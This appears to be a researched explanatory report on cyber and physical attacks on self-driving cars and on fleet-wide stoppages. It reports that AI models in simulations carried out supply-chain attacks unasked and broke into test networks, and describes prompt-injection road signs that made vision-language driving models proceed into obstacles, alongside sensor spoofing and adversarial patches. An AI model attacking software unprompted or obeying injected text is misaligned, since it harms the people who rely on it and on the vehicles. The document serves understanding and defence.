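A developer can record where each batch of data came from, have two suppliers label the same sample and compare the results, and limit how much any one supplier contributes. The separate checker that rejects a path through a solid object also helps, if it wasn't trained on the same data. It would stop a car from hitting a wall, but it wouldn't notice a missed stop sign at an empty junction.

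AI models that write code are also becoming software suppliers. A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that other people will install. AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without being asked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A self-driving car company that uses such a model to write code would need to review the model's changes as it would an outside contractor's.

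### Servers, apps and remote workers

The operator's servers track every car and send each one its destination. An intruder there could follow a passenger's movements, copy recordings, send cars to the wrong place or take them out of service. In September 2022 someone caused a traffic jam in Moscow by using false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to the same area. Those taxis had human drivers, but a driverless fleet would have followed the orders too. However, if a car accepts only a destination from the server and works out its own path, a false order can't make it run a red light.

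The passenger app gives an attacker more limited access to the servers. A thief who steals one account might be able to unlock a car, change a destination or read somebody's trip history. The usual defences are a secure login and a server that accepts only a few commands from the app. *Cybersecurity in self-driving cars* (2018), from the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, describes a hypothetical car that won't pick up its owner until she has paid $100 in Bitcoin. For most criminals, extortion is a more likely motive than causing a crash because it makes money.

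Remote assistance lets people outside the car influence how it drives. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, and about half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An attacker who took over an agent's account could send false answers to cars that request help. In January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer by mistake, which led a waiting Waymo to drive past a school bus.

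The harm a false answer can do depends on the limits built into the car. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its agents never steer, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but they have done so only in training. Tesla told the senator that its remote workers sometimes drive its cars, at up to 10 mph, TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports. A car has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 10 mph as at 2 mph, so an intruder could do considerably more harm at the higher limit.

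Every company that Senator Markey questioned said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident. The doubt seems fair, because a car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall if its sensors detect the wall, but it requests help when it can't reliably identify what its sensors are detecting.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said of its cars, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* quotes this alongside Markey's view that the arrangement has "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Peña may well be right that there is no remote steering link to hijack, but an attacker could still use the update channel to change how the car drives.

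### Has a break-in hurt anyone?

Most car hacks that make the news don't come close to controlling the steering. At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest, researchers win money for breaking into car equipment through zero-days, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about. In January 2026 they found 76 in three days and earned $1,047,000, or nearly $14,000 per flaw, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*. They found 37 of these on the first day. On the last day, they targeted touchscreen radios from Alpine, Kenwood and Sony and chargers for electric cars, and one team installed the video game *Doom* on a charger.

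In the Jeep, the radio was only the entry point. The contest shows that skilled people can still break into radios quite reliably, but a car that keeps its radio well separated from the computers that control driving would stop them there. Hacks of company servers have a similar limit. In January 2025 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah reported a flaw in a Subaru employee website that let them unlock and start customers' cars and see a year of their movements, but not control steering or braking.

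It is hard to establish whether an intruder has ever caused a self-driving car to injure someone. None of Waymo's six recalls from 2024 to mid-2026 involved an intruder, and neither did the Cruise crash. But these are only a few events at two companies, so they can't rule out a case elsewhere.

The best official count of suspected hacks concerns ordinary cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), which closed the investigation of the Jeep and related models, covers 1,424,519 vehicles and lists 30 complaints of suspected hacking or theft, 26 filed after the magazine story. Most were about features such as the radio or air conditioning, and NHTSA could not confirm hacking in any of them. It recorded no crashes or injuries. This is reassuring about the Jeep, whose flaw was open for a limited time and known to few people. It is weaker evidence about hacking in general, because Miller says the attack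 left almost no forensic trace. An investigator looking at a wrecked car might have blamed the driver.

Kara Kockelman, who teaches transport engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, considers hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis, according to 林 (2026), in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*. She gives the example of malicious software that forces cars to stop running until someone clears it. She still expects robotaxis to be safer than human drivers, perhaps five or ten times safer with proper support. Crash statistics can support a claim about ordinary driving, but they are little help in predicting an attack that has not yet happened, because attackers choose when to act and may not do so at a steady rate.

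### What changes when AI does the hacking

At Cruise, Valasek aimed to make an attack more work than it was worth. Threatpost's *Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller* (2018) reported that he and Miller did not think self-driving cars were heading for a security disaster, at least not yet. The Jeep attack had taken two experts three years of research. A year later, Miller complained that hardly anyone had repeated such work because it was so hard to get started.

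AI may be removing that protection. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a much harder network, which the institute built with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had a goal and a connection to the network, but no passwords for its Windows accounts, and they built or repaired their own tools.

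*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, one of the Windows protections was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users.

The test also included no cars, so applying its result to self-driving vehicles is an inference. The inference is strongest for an operator's office network, because a company that runs robotaxis has employee accounts and administrators much like those in the test. The people who approve updates also work on that network. The inference is weaker for the car itself, which runs specialised software on unusual hardware that an attacker may have to buy and take apart.

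A test by the security firm Irregular comes somewhat closer to the Jeep problem, because models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

Safeguards on the public versions of these models should stop most people from using them this way, but they don't help once someone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at hacking, but warned that this might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If it does hold, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be available to download by the middle of 2027.

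Defenders can use the same models, and they also have the source code. A developer could have an AI system search every release for flaws and fix them before the software reaches the cars. But fixes take time to distribute, and Waymo needed 12 days in November 2025 to get its school bus fix to the whole fleet. If attackers could turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack on a car in about 15 hours, an operator would have to take its cars off the road until it had fixed them.

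## Can the sensors and the neural networks be fooled on real roads?

An attacker can misdirect a self-driving car without breaking into its computers, because its cameras and lidar record whatever light reaches them from the street. Code signing and a well-guarded gateway, which protect against an attack like the one on the Jeep, don't prevent this because the attacker manipulates the scene while the genuine software runs as its developers intended.

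An attacker can interfere with what the car's sensors measure or with how its neural networks interpret the measurements. Sensor spoofing means sending false physical signals to a camera, lidar, radar or satellite receiver so that the car measures something that isn't there. An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a learned model give a wrong output, even if the sensor records it correctly. A network can also misread a scene by chance, such as by missing a crouching pedestrian, but an attacker searches for such errors and can then cause them on demand.

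### Searching for an error

Take a network f that receives an image x and should output the label y, such as "stop sign". A loss function L measures how wrong the output is. Training adjusts the network to make L small, whereas an attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the image to make L large. The task is to find the change d that

maximises L(f(x + d), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

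The bound ε keeps the altered image close to the original. Researchers often set it at 8 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that people rarely notice. The calculus that developers use to train the network also shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error.

A very simple network shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to fool it. Suppose the network multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and bases its decision on the total. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total increases it by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail when somebody calculates changes of the same size to mislead it.

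The calculation is easiest for an attacker who has a copy of the network. Without one, the attacker can design the change on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can use the Transformer backbone, the large general-purpose part of many recent driving models, but not the part that turns its output into a path. They report that this was enough to degrade both modular systems and vision-language driving models. However, their method changes the digital image itself, which someone at the roadside can't do.

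### What a physical attack has to survive

A physical attacker can usually alter only one part of the scene, for example by putting a printed patch on a sign. The patch's area is limited, but it can use any colour a printer can reproduce. It also has to keep working as the car approaches. A sign that is 20 pixels wide at 50 metres is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres, while the angle and lighting change and the camera shakes. The attacker therefore searches for a patch that produces a large error on average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions.

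Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that adjusting a patch for lighting, colour and camera resolution can decide whether an attack works. They placed patches in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, to make a driving system called TCP stop for no reason. The adjusted patch stopped the car in all three trials. Neither random noise nor a patch optimised without those adjustments had any effect. Even with the adjusted patch, they had to switch off the simulator's realistic lighting on the patch because it bleached the colours, which an attacker could not do on a real road.

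### False echoes and false positions

Lidar measures distance by timing echoes, so a device that sends its own pulse at the right moment can create a point where there is no object. An echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds early makes a surface seem 10 metres closer. Imitating a car takes many points, and Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that the attacker must control their number, distance and arrangement. A moving target is harder still because the false signal has to match its motion.

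Other attacks make real objects disappear. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes a test that used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a lidar on a moving car. The attack succeeded in 167 of 200 attempts, but the car was travelling at less than 10 km/h and the antenna was within 4 metres. At 50 km/h, a car would be within range of an antenna at the kerb for well under a second, so the attacker would probably have to drive alongside. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that flat mirrors, which need no electronics, could add objects to lidar data or remove them by redirecting the sensor's beams, and that this triggered hazardous driving in Autoware, an open-source driving system.

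A car that finds its position by matching lidar readings to a map can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a roadside device that interferes with this matching. It assumes the target vehicle follows a fixed route, like a driverless bus, and uses lidar alone, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, which have many more features that can be used for matching.

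Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and which a laser can't reach. If the lidar's position estimate jumps a metre sideways and the inertial sensors recorded no such movement, the car can reject the lidar's estimate. They found that this detected their own attack accurately. However, position estimates from inertial sensors drift. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration grows to an error of half a metre in position after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so the check works better against a sudden jump than against a slow pull.

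Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of who sent them. A nearby transmitter can drown them out with false ones. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used this method to lead a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. A self-driving car is a harder target because it can compare the satellite position with its lidar, map and inertial sensors. But in 2020 researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used recorded drives to show that false satellite signals could shift even a position estimate combining these sources far enough to take a car out of its lane, if the signals arrived when the other sources were uncertain.

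Many cameras record an image line by line, so a flickering laser can leave a coloured stripe across the picture of a traffic light. The survey *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes this attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a cheaper one, in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a network classified the sign as 80 km/h.

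### Stickers on signs

Since about 2017, researchers have used stickers to hide stop signs from neural networks, but mostly from networks that no car maker uses. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the published methods work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from large brands. They then designed patches with three methods, using two stand-in networks for each method, and printed them. They targeted stop signs and 25 mph signs, where the car could recognise them.

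This gave 30 combinations of patch, sign and car, and the researchers tested each one three times. The patch hid the sign every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

Wang and colleagues think that one reason is memory. They showed each car a sign for a second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had it in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. If the car has five chances to detect the sign, and the patch has an independent 50% chance of working each time, the patch hides the sign with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A fake sign only has to be detected once, so with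 the same odds it fools the car with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

The calculation is sound, but memory can't be the main reason these cars resisted the patches. The only car without memory resisted all six patches tried on it, and the car that was fooled had memory. Differences between the stand-in networks and the cars' own networks probably mattered more.

The 6.7% figure understates a determined attacker's chance of success, because both working patches hid stop signs from the same model of car. An attacker who wanted to target that model could rent one, try six patches in an afternoon and keep the two that worked.

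The test may also have overstated the danger. The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and the researchers judged success by the sign shown on the display, so the results don't reveal whether a car would have braked. The cars also had human drivers. A robotaxi with a detailed map already has the location of permanent stop signs, so hiding one would probably achieve little. The map helps less with a fake sign, which the car could mistake for a newly installed one, or with a real sign held by a road worker.

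### Text that a model treats as an order

An ordinary sign-recognition network sorts signs into a fixed list of types, so it cannot interpret the words "turn left" on a placard. A vision-language model can read the words, and it is trained to follow written instructions. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it and treat it as a command.

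*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on several robotic systems, including DriveLM, a driving method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. The researchers used a program to search for wording and colours that worked across many images. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the action the attacker wanted on 82% of images not used to design them, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 51% with a sign and 33% without.

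The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, this attack will become easier as models read better, unless developers also train them not to act on every sign they read. Both models date from 2024 and neither had special training for driving, so the percentages may not apply to a current driving model.

Burbano and colleagues also printed their signs and photographed them from a small robot car, with a second robot blocking its path, so the correct answer was to stop. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. One answer included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, and then gave the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which bystanders might not be able to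 read, also worked on DriveLM.

A developer could make the model ignore all text in the scene, but it would then miss a hand-lettered "road closed" sign. Accepting instructions only from people who can prove their identity might work for a household robot, but a road worker with a sign has no credentials that a passing car could check. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation, which is much harder than filtering it out.

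The separate checker for solid objects would prevent the car from driving into the robot whatever the sign says, but it would not prevent a left turn into an empty side street. Waymo's design also limits the exposure because its slower vision-language model contributes only in unusual scenes, though an attacker can create such a scene with a few cones and a placard.

### When does a fooled network mean a misdirected car?

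Most of the research measures errors by a single network. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call these model-level failures and distinguish them from system-level failures, in which the vehicle does something wrong. Their search found 9,748 papers from 2017 to early 2024, and their survey included 21. That ratio makes system-level studies look rarer than they are, because the search was broad and many of the papers were about something else. But the reviewers also excluded 29 of the 50 papers they had selected for full reading, some because they never ran a driving system or didn't report what the vehicle did.

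An error has to pass through several stages before it causes a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces these stages for an attack that hides an object from lidar. The lidar has to miss the object, the car has to rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensor data, and the miss has to continue while the object is close. The planner chooses a path through the object only if all three conditions hold. Tracking software makes the attack harder because it keeps track of recently detected objects through short gaps in detection. If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed once in eight attempts.

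Wong and colleagues tested how much the later stages help. Besides their stopping patches, they designed patches to steer a simulated car out of its lane or past a turn, and tried them on TCP and another system, NEAT. Both networks produced paths pointing the wrong way, but the cars stayed on course. Both systems have a rule that ignores the network's path if it points too far from the next satellite waypoint on the route. When the researchers switched off TCP's rule, the patch steered the car out of its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without the rule, probably because the controller that turns a path into steering commands smoothed out the error.

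These systems date from 2021 and 2022 and drive by camera. The attacker had copies of their networks. The researchers also assumed that the satellite positions were genuine. An attacker who could falsify those as well could use the protective rule to steer the car.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found much less protection. The researchers ran Transfuser and Interfuser, two systems that combine cameras with lidar, along a simulated 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic and disturbed only the camera images. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor, which is multiplied by 0.7 for each red light the car runs and by 0.5 for each pedestrian it hits. Transfuser scored 100 with undisturbed images, but 0.13 when every frame was blurred to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser. It finished 65% of the route with a penalty factor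 of 0.0019, about the same as for hitting nine pedestrians. Blurring only about two frames a second still cut the score to 36.

Transfuser's lidar kept working throughout, so a second sensor evidently doesn't guarantee that the software will rely on it when the first one fails, perhaps because the training data contained few examples in which the two disagreed. Interfuser has a separate safety controller that restricts its network's choices, and generally lost less of its score, although constant blur reduced it from 74 to 1.5.

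Other results in the study are erratic. Transfuser scored 100 when strong simulated interference hit every fourth frame, but 22 when it hit only every eleventh. Interfuser scored higher in several attacked runs than in the undisturbed run, where it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. On a single route, the score depends heavily on whether the disturbance coincides with a pedestrian or a red light. The drop of up to 99% that Sahu and colleagues report is therefore a worst case rather than a typical effect.

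### Steering a car to somebody else's destination

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that diverts a self-driving car to a destination chosen by the attacker, whereas most attacks aim to cause a crash or a traffic violation. In simulations, the attacker's car drove about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with a screen on its back showing a pattern that changed in response to the victim's driving. The victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, both when driven by SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, and when driven by TCP. The attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one junction, but in 20 of 26 on routes with three.

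Wong and colleagues could not steer the same system, TCP, off course. The results may differ because a pattern that changes with the car's response can correct small errors before they add up, while a patch stuck to the road can't. But the two teams used different versions of TCP and of the simulator, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

In a separate test on one route, Sun and colleagues tried the attack in 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed to hold the car to the whole route in three of them, two with heavy rain and one with a low sun that changed the colours on the screen. They also tested the patterns indoors on a model car that followed a phone screen. The car was programmed to go straight, but in one room it steered an average of about 20 degrees to the left and 13 degrees to the right when the matching patterns appeared. This shows that the patterns can work with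 a real camera and real light, but there was no traffic and the car had no planned route to return to.

A robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map would be harder to fool, and its operator could see that it had left its route. It is less clear whether anyone would react in time, because robotaxis also leave their planned routes for ordinary reasons such as closed streets.

### Is it easier to stop a car than to crash it?

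None of these experiments used a working robotaxi, so they don't directly measure a robotaxi's risk. However, some cars on sale have been fooled in tests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe two teams that tested Tesla's driver assistance. One team led a car into the opposite lane with three marks on the road. The other projected images of people and signs, and cars reacted as if they were real.

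Attacks may also succeed less often against whole cars because they were designed for a network in isolation. In 2023 Wang's group found that existing methods for hiding objects failed to cause system-level violations in simulation. Attackers can also learn about the stages that follow the network, and when the researchers took account of factors such as how fast the car could brake and where its camera sat, the success rate rose by about 70%.

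These protections also work better against some attacks than others. Suppose a car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar detects an obstacle. An attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a pedestrian, but only one to stop the car. If the car braked only when both sensors agreed, it would be harder to stop the car and easier to hide the pedestrian. Most developers would rather have a car brake unnecessarily than hit someone, so they will tend to choose the design that is easier to stop. The memory for signs has the same effect, which is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that their stopping patches worked on all three systems they tried.

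In the best-known case on real streets, protesters in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars in July 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which took no optimisation. Stopping a car is much less dangerous than steering it into a wall, but a car that brakes hard on a freeway can cause a collision, and somebody who wants to reach the passenger may only need the car to stand still.

### Defences and how they fail

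Comparing sensors is the most natural defence, and it works best when an attack affects only one of them. But a single object can fool several at once. The survey by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes a 3D-printed traffic cone that both camera and lidar software missed, although to a person it just looked broken. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that places false lidar points where they agree with the camera image, so the comparison finds no conflict. A lidar can vary the timing of its pulses to make them harder to imitate, but this does not help against a mirror, which reflects the genuine pulses.

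Developers can also train the network on attacked images with the correct labels. This makes it more resistant to the kinds of attack included in training, but gives little assurance against others. It also takes extra computing and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defences come with a proof that no patch below a given size can change the network's answer. The proof doesn't apply if the attacker uses a larger patch or blurs the whole picture.

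Another approach is to clean each image before the network receives it. Sun and colleagues tried a filter that smooths areas with unusually sharp detail, which adversarial patches tend to have. The filter took about 11 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for driving, but hijacks still succeeded in 9 of 14 runs, down from 13 of 14. In four of the five failed hijacks, the victim had already followed the attacker for at least 98% of the way.

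Sahu and colleagues built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, taking a fraction of a millisecond for each. But it was tested on the same three kinds of attack it had been trained on, and none was designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about a detector can use optimisation to find a change that fools both the network and the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017 by attacking them directly. Sahu and colleagues argue that fooling both systems with sound or electromagnetic waves would require very precise signals in a noisy environment, which is plausible but untested.

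The test produced no false alarms in 1,780 normal cases, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17% (3/1,780). A car that checks 20 frames a second for ten hours a day processes 720,000 frames, so at that rate it could raise about 1,200 false alarms a day. The developer would have to require several alarms in a row before the car responds, which would give a real attack more time.

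When the detector is triggered, Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt or a switch to a simpler backup controller. Halting is reasonable if the cameras are useless, but it also lets an attacker stop the car just by setting off the detector. If the lidar and radar still agree, slowing down and using them to drive to a safer place would make such an attack less effective, provided that the backup controller can drive without the cameras.

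## What happens when one fault reaches every car in a fleet?

The cars in a fleet share software, maps, servers and remote staff, so one fault can halt hundreds of them together. A single robotaxi that halts because its cameras are useless blocks only one lane. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables many vehicles, or several supposedly independent safeguards, at once.

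Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars and each breaks down independently on one day in 1,000. About three stop each day, and ten or more stop on only about one day in 900. Now suppose instead that the cars never fail separately, but a shared fault stops all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still three a day. Ten recovery crews that can each move one car an hour would clear three cars within an hour, but they would need 300 hours, or more than twelve days, to clear all 3,000.

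A backup also helps less when the same cause can disable both it and the main computer. In the earlier example, if 1% of the braking computer's failures have a cause that also disables its backup, such as a bug in software they share, the two fail together about once in 10 million hours instead of once in 10 billion.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

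Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistance worker before crossing and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to a large fleet.

The arrangement worked for several hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi rides, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected dark signals from about noon. At about 3 pm it began to recall some cars because its own buildings had lost power. Requests surged at about 5 pm. The sun sets at about that time in December, which may have made the junctions harder to read, though Waymo gave no reason for the surge. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions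 while they waited. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its rides and sped up efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a different one, over three-quarters of the crossings would have been free of long stops. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times.

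The remaining delays obstructed emergency services. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases from fire department records. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told self-driving car companies to avoid the area. The first case came well before the 5 pm surge, so the backlog of requests can't explain all three cases.

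Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The 911 service was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its staff recorded only some of the incidents, but it warns that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

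SFCTA reports that Waymo told city supervisors the surge in requests for remote assistance had also slowed its hotline. Firefighters use the hotline when a car will not move, so the surge slowed both remote assistance and its backup.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports him, since Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge. But Waymo had also designed its cars to wait at a junction until they received an answer, however long that took.

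### How the queue gets out of hand

Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car requests help once every 40 minutes. The team then receives 20 requests a minute, half of what it can handle, so a car rarely waits long.

In a blackout, each of the 800 cars requests help after every 10 minutes of driving. At first, 80 requests arrive each minute and the team can answer 40, so the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. It stops growing only because waiting cars make no new requests. Once 400 cars are waiting, the 400 still driving make 40 requests a minute, which the team can keep up with. Each car then waits 10 minutes for every 10 minutes it drives.

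A blocked junction may also take longer to assess. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the team can handle only 20 requests a minute. The queue then settles at 600 cars, and the wait rises to 30 minutes.

Answering requests for help in the wrong order makes the delays even longer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the workers answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have helped the one in front of it.

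Waymo has added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. In the example, the team could just about keep up if each car drove for 20 minutes between requests. Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency. It would not tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

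San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, to make the companies test those plans in exercises with the city, and to give the city data on where and for how long cars stop. City departments also want their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing, KQED reported. Koopman goes further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. CPUC staff have since requested Waymo's procedures for rider safety during disruptions, and the company supplied them in May, according to CPUC (2026).

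In San Francisco's next large stoppage, on 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic around the fireworks show immobilised dozens of Waymo cars, and shuttle buses got stuck behind them. Marking a blackout region would not have prevented this. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some of the idling cars ran out of battery. The president of the firefighters' union described lines of robotaxis in which the first car does not know what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights". Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for new standards, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026).

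### Wuhan and other stoppages

Unlike the San Francisco trouble, which began outside the fleet, an earlier case in the city began inside it. *Wired* magazine reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped there in June 2022 after they lost contact with a company server.

The best-documented stoppage in China happened on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go service. Police began to receive reports of stopped cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. The police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending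 some of them, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

A passenger named Lu was stranded for nearly two hours in a robotaxi on the Third Ring Road while lorries drove past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which the car's help line repeatedly disconnects his calls. The doors could open, but getting out meant stepping into fast traffic.

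The police blamed a "system failure". Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). A commentary by 数智研究社, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars stopped on the spot because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. This is plausible, since support staff told one passenger there was a network fault, but no official finding confirms it. The same passenger reached the help line within seconds, so the line had not failed completely and may have been overloaded.

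The fault at Baidu also held up its competitors for months. China suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). It gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, at first only in outlying districts.

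### When somebody wants the cars to stop

An accidental fault happens at an arbitrary time, but an attacker can wait for an evening when the fire service is already busy. With one malicious update or one stolen shutdown command, an attacker could reach every car without knowing how to steer any of them.

An attacker could also exploit the queue for remote help without breaking into any system. A few dozen people with traffic cones could confuse cars at junctions across a city, so that many request help at once. Jamming the mobile signal in one district would stop replies from reaching the cars there.

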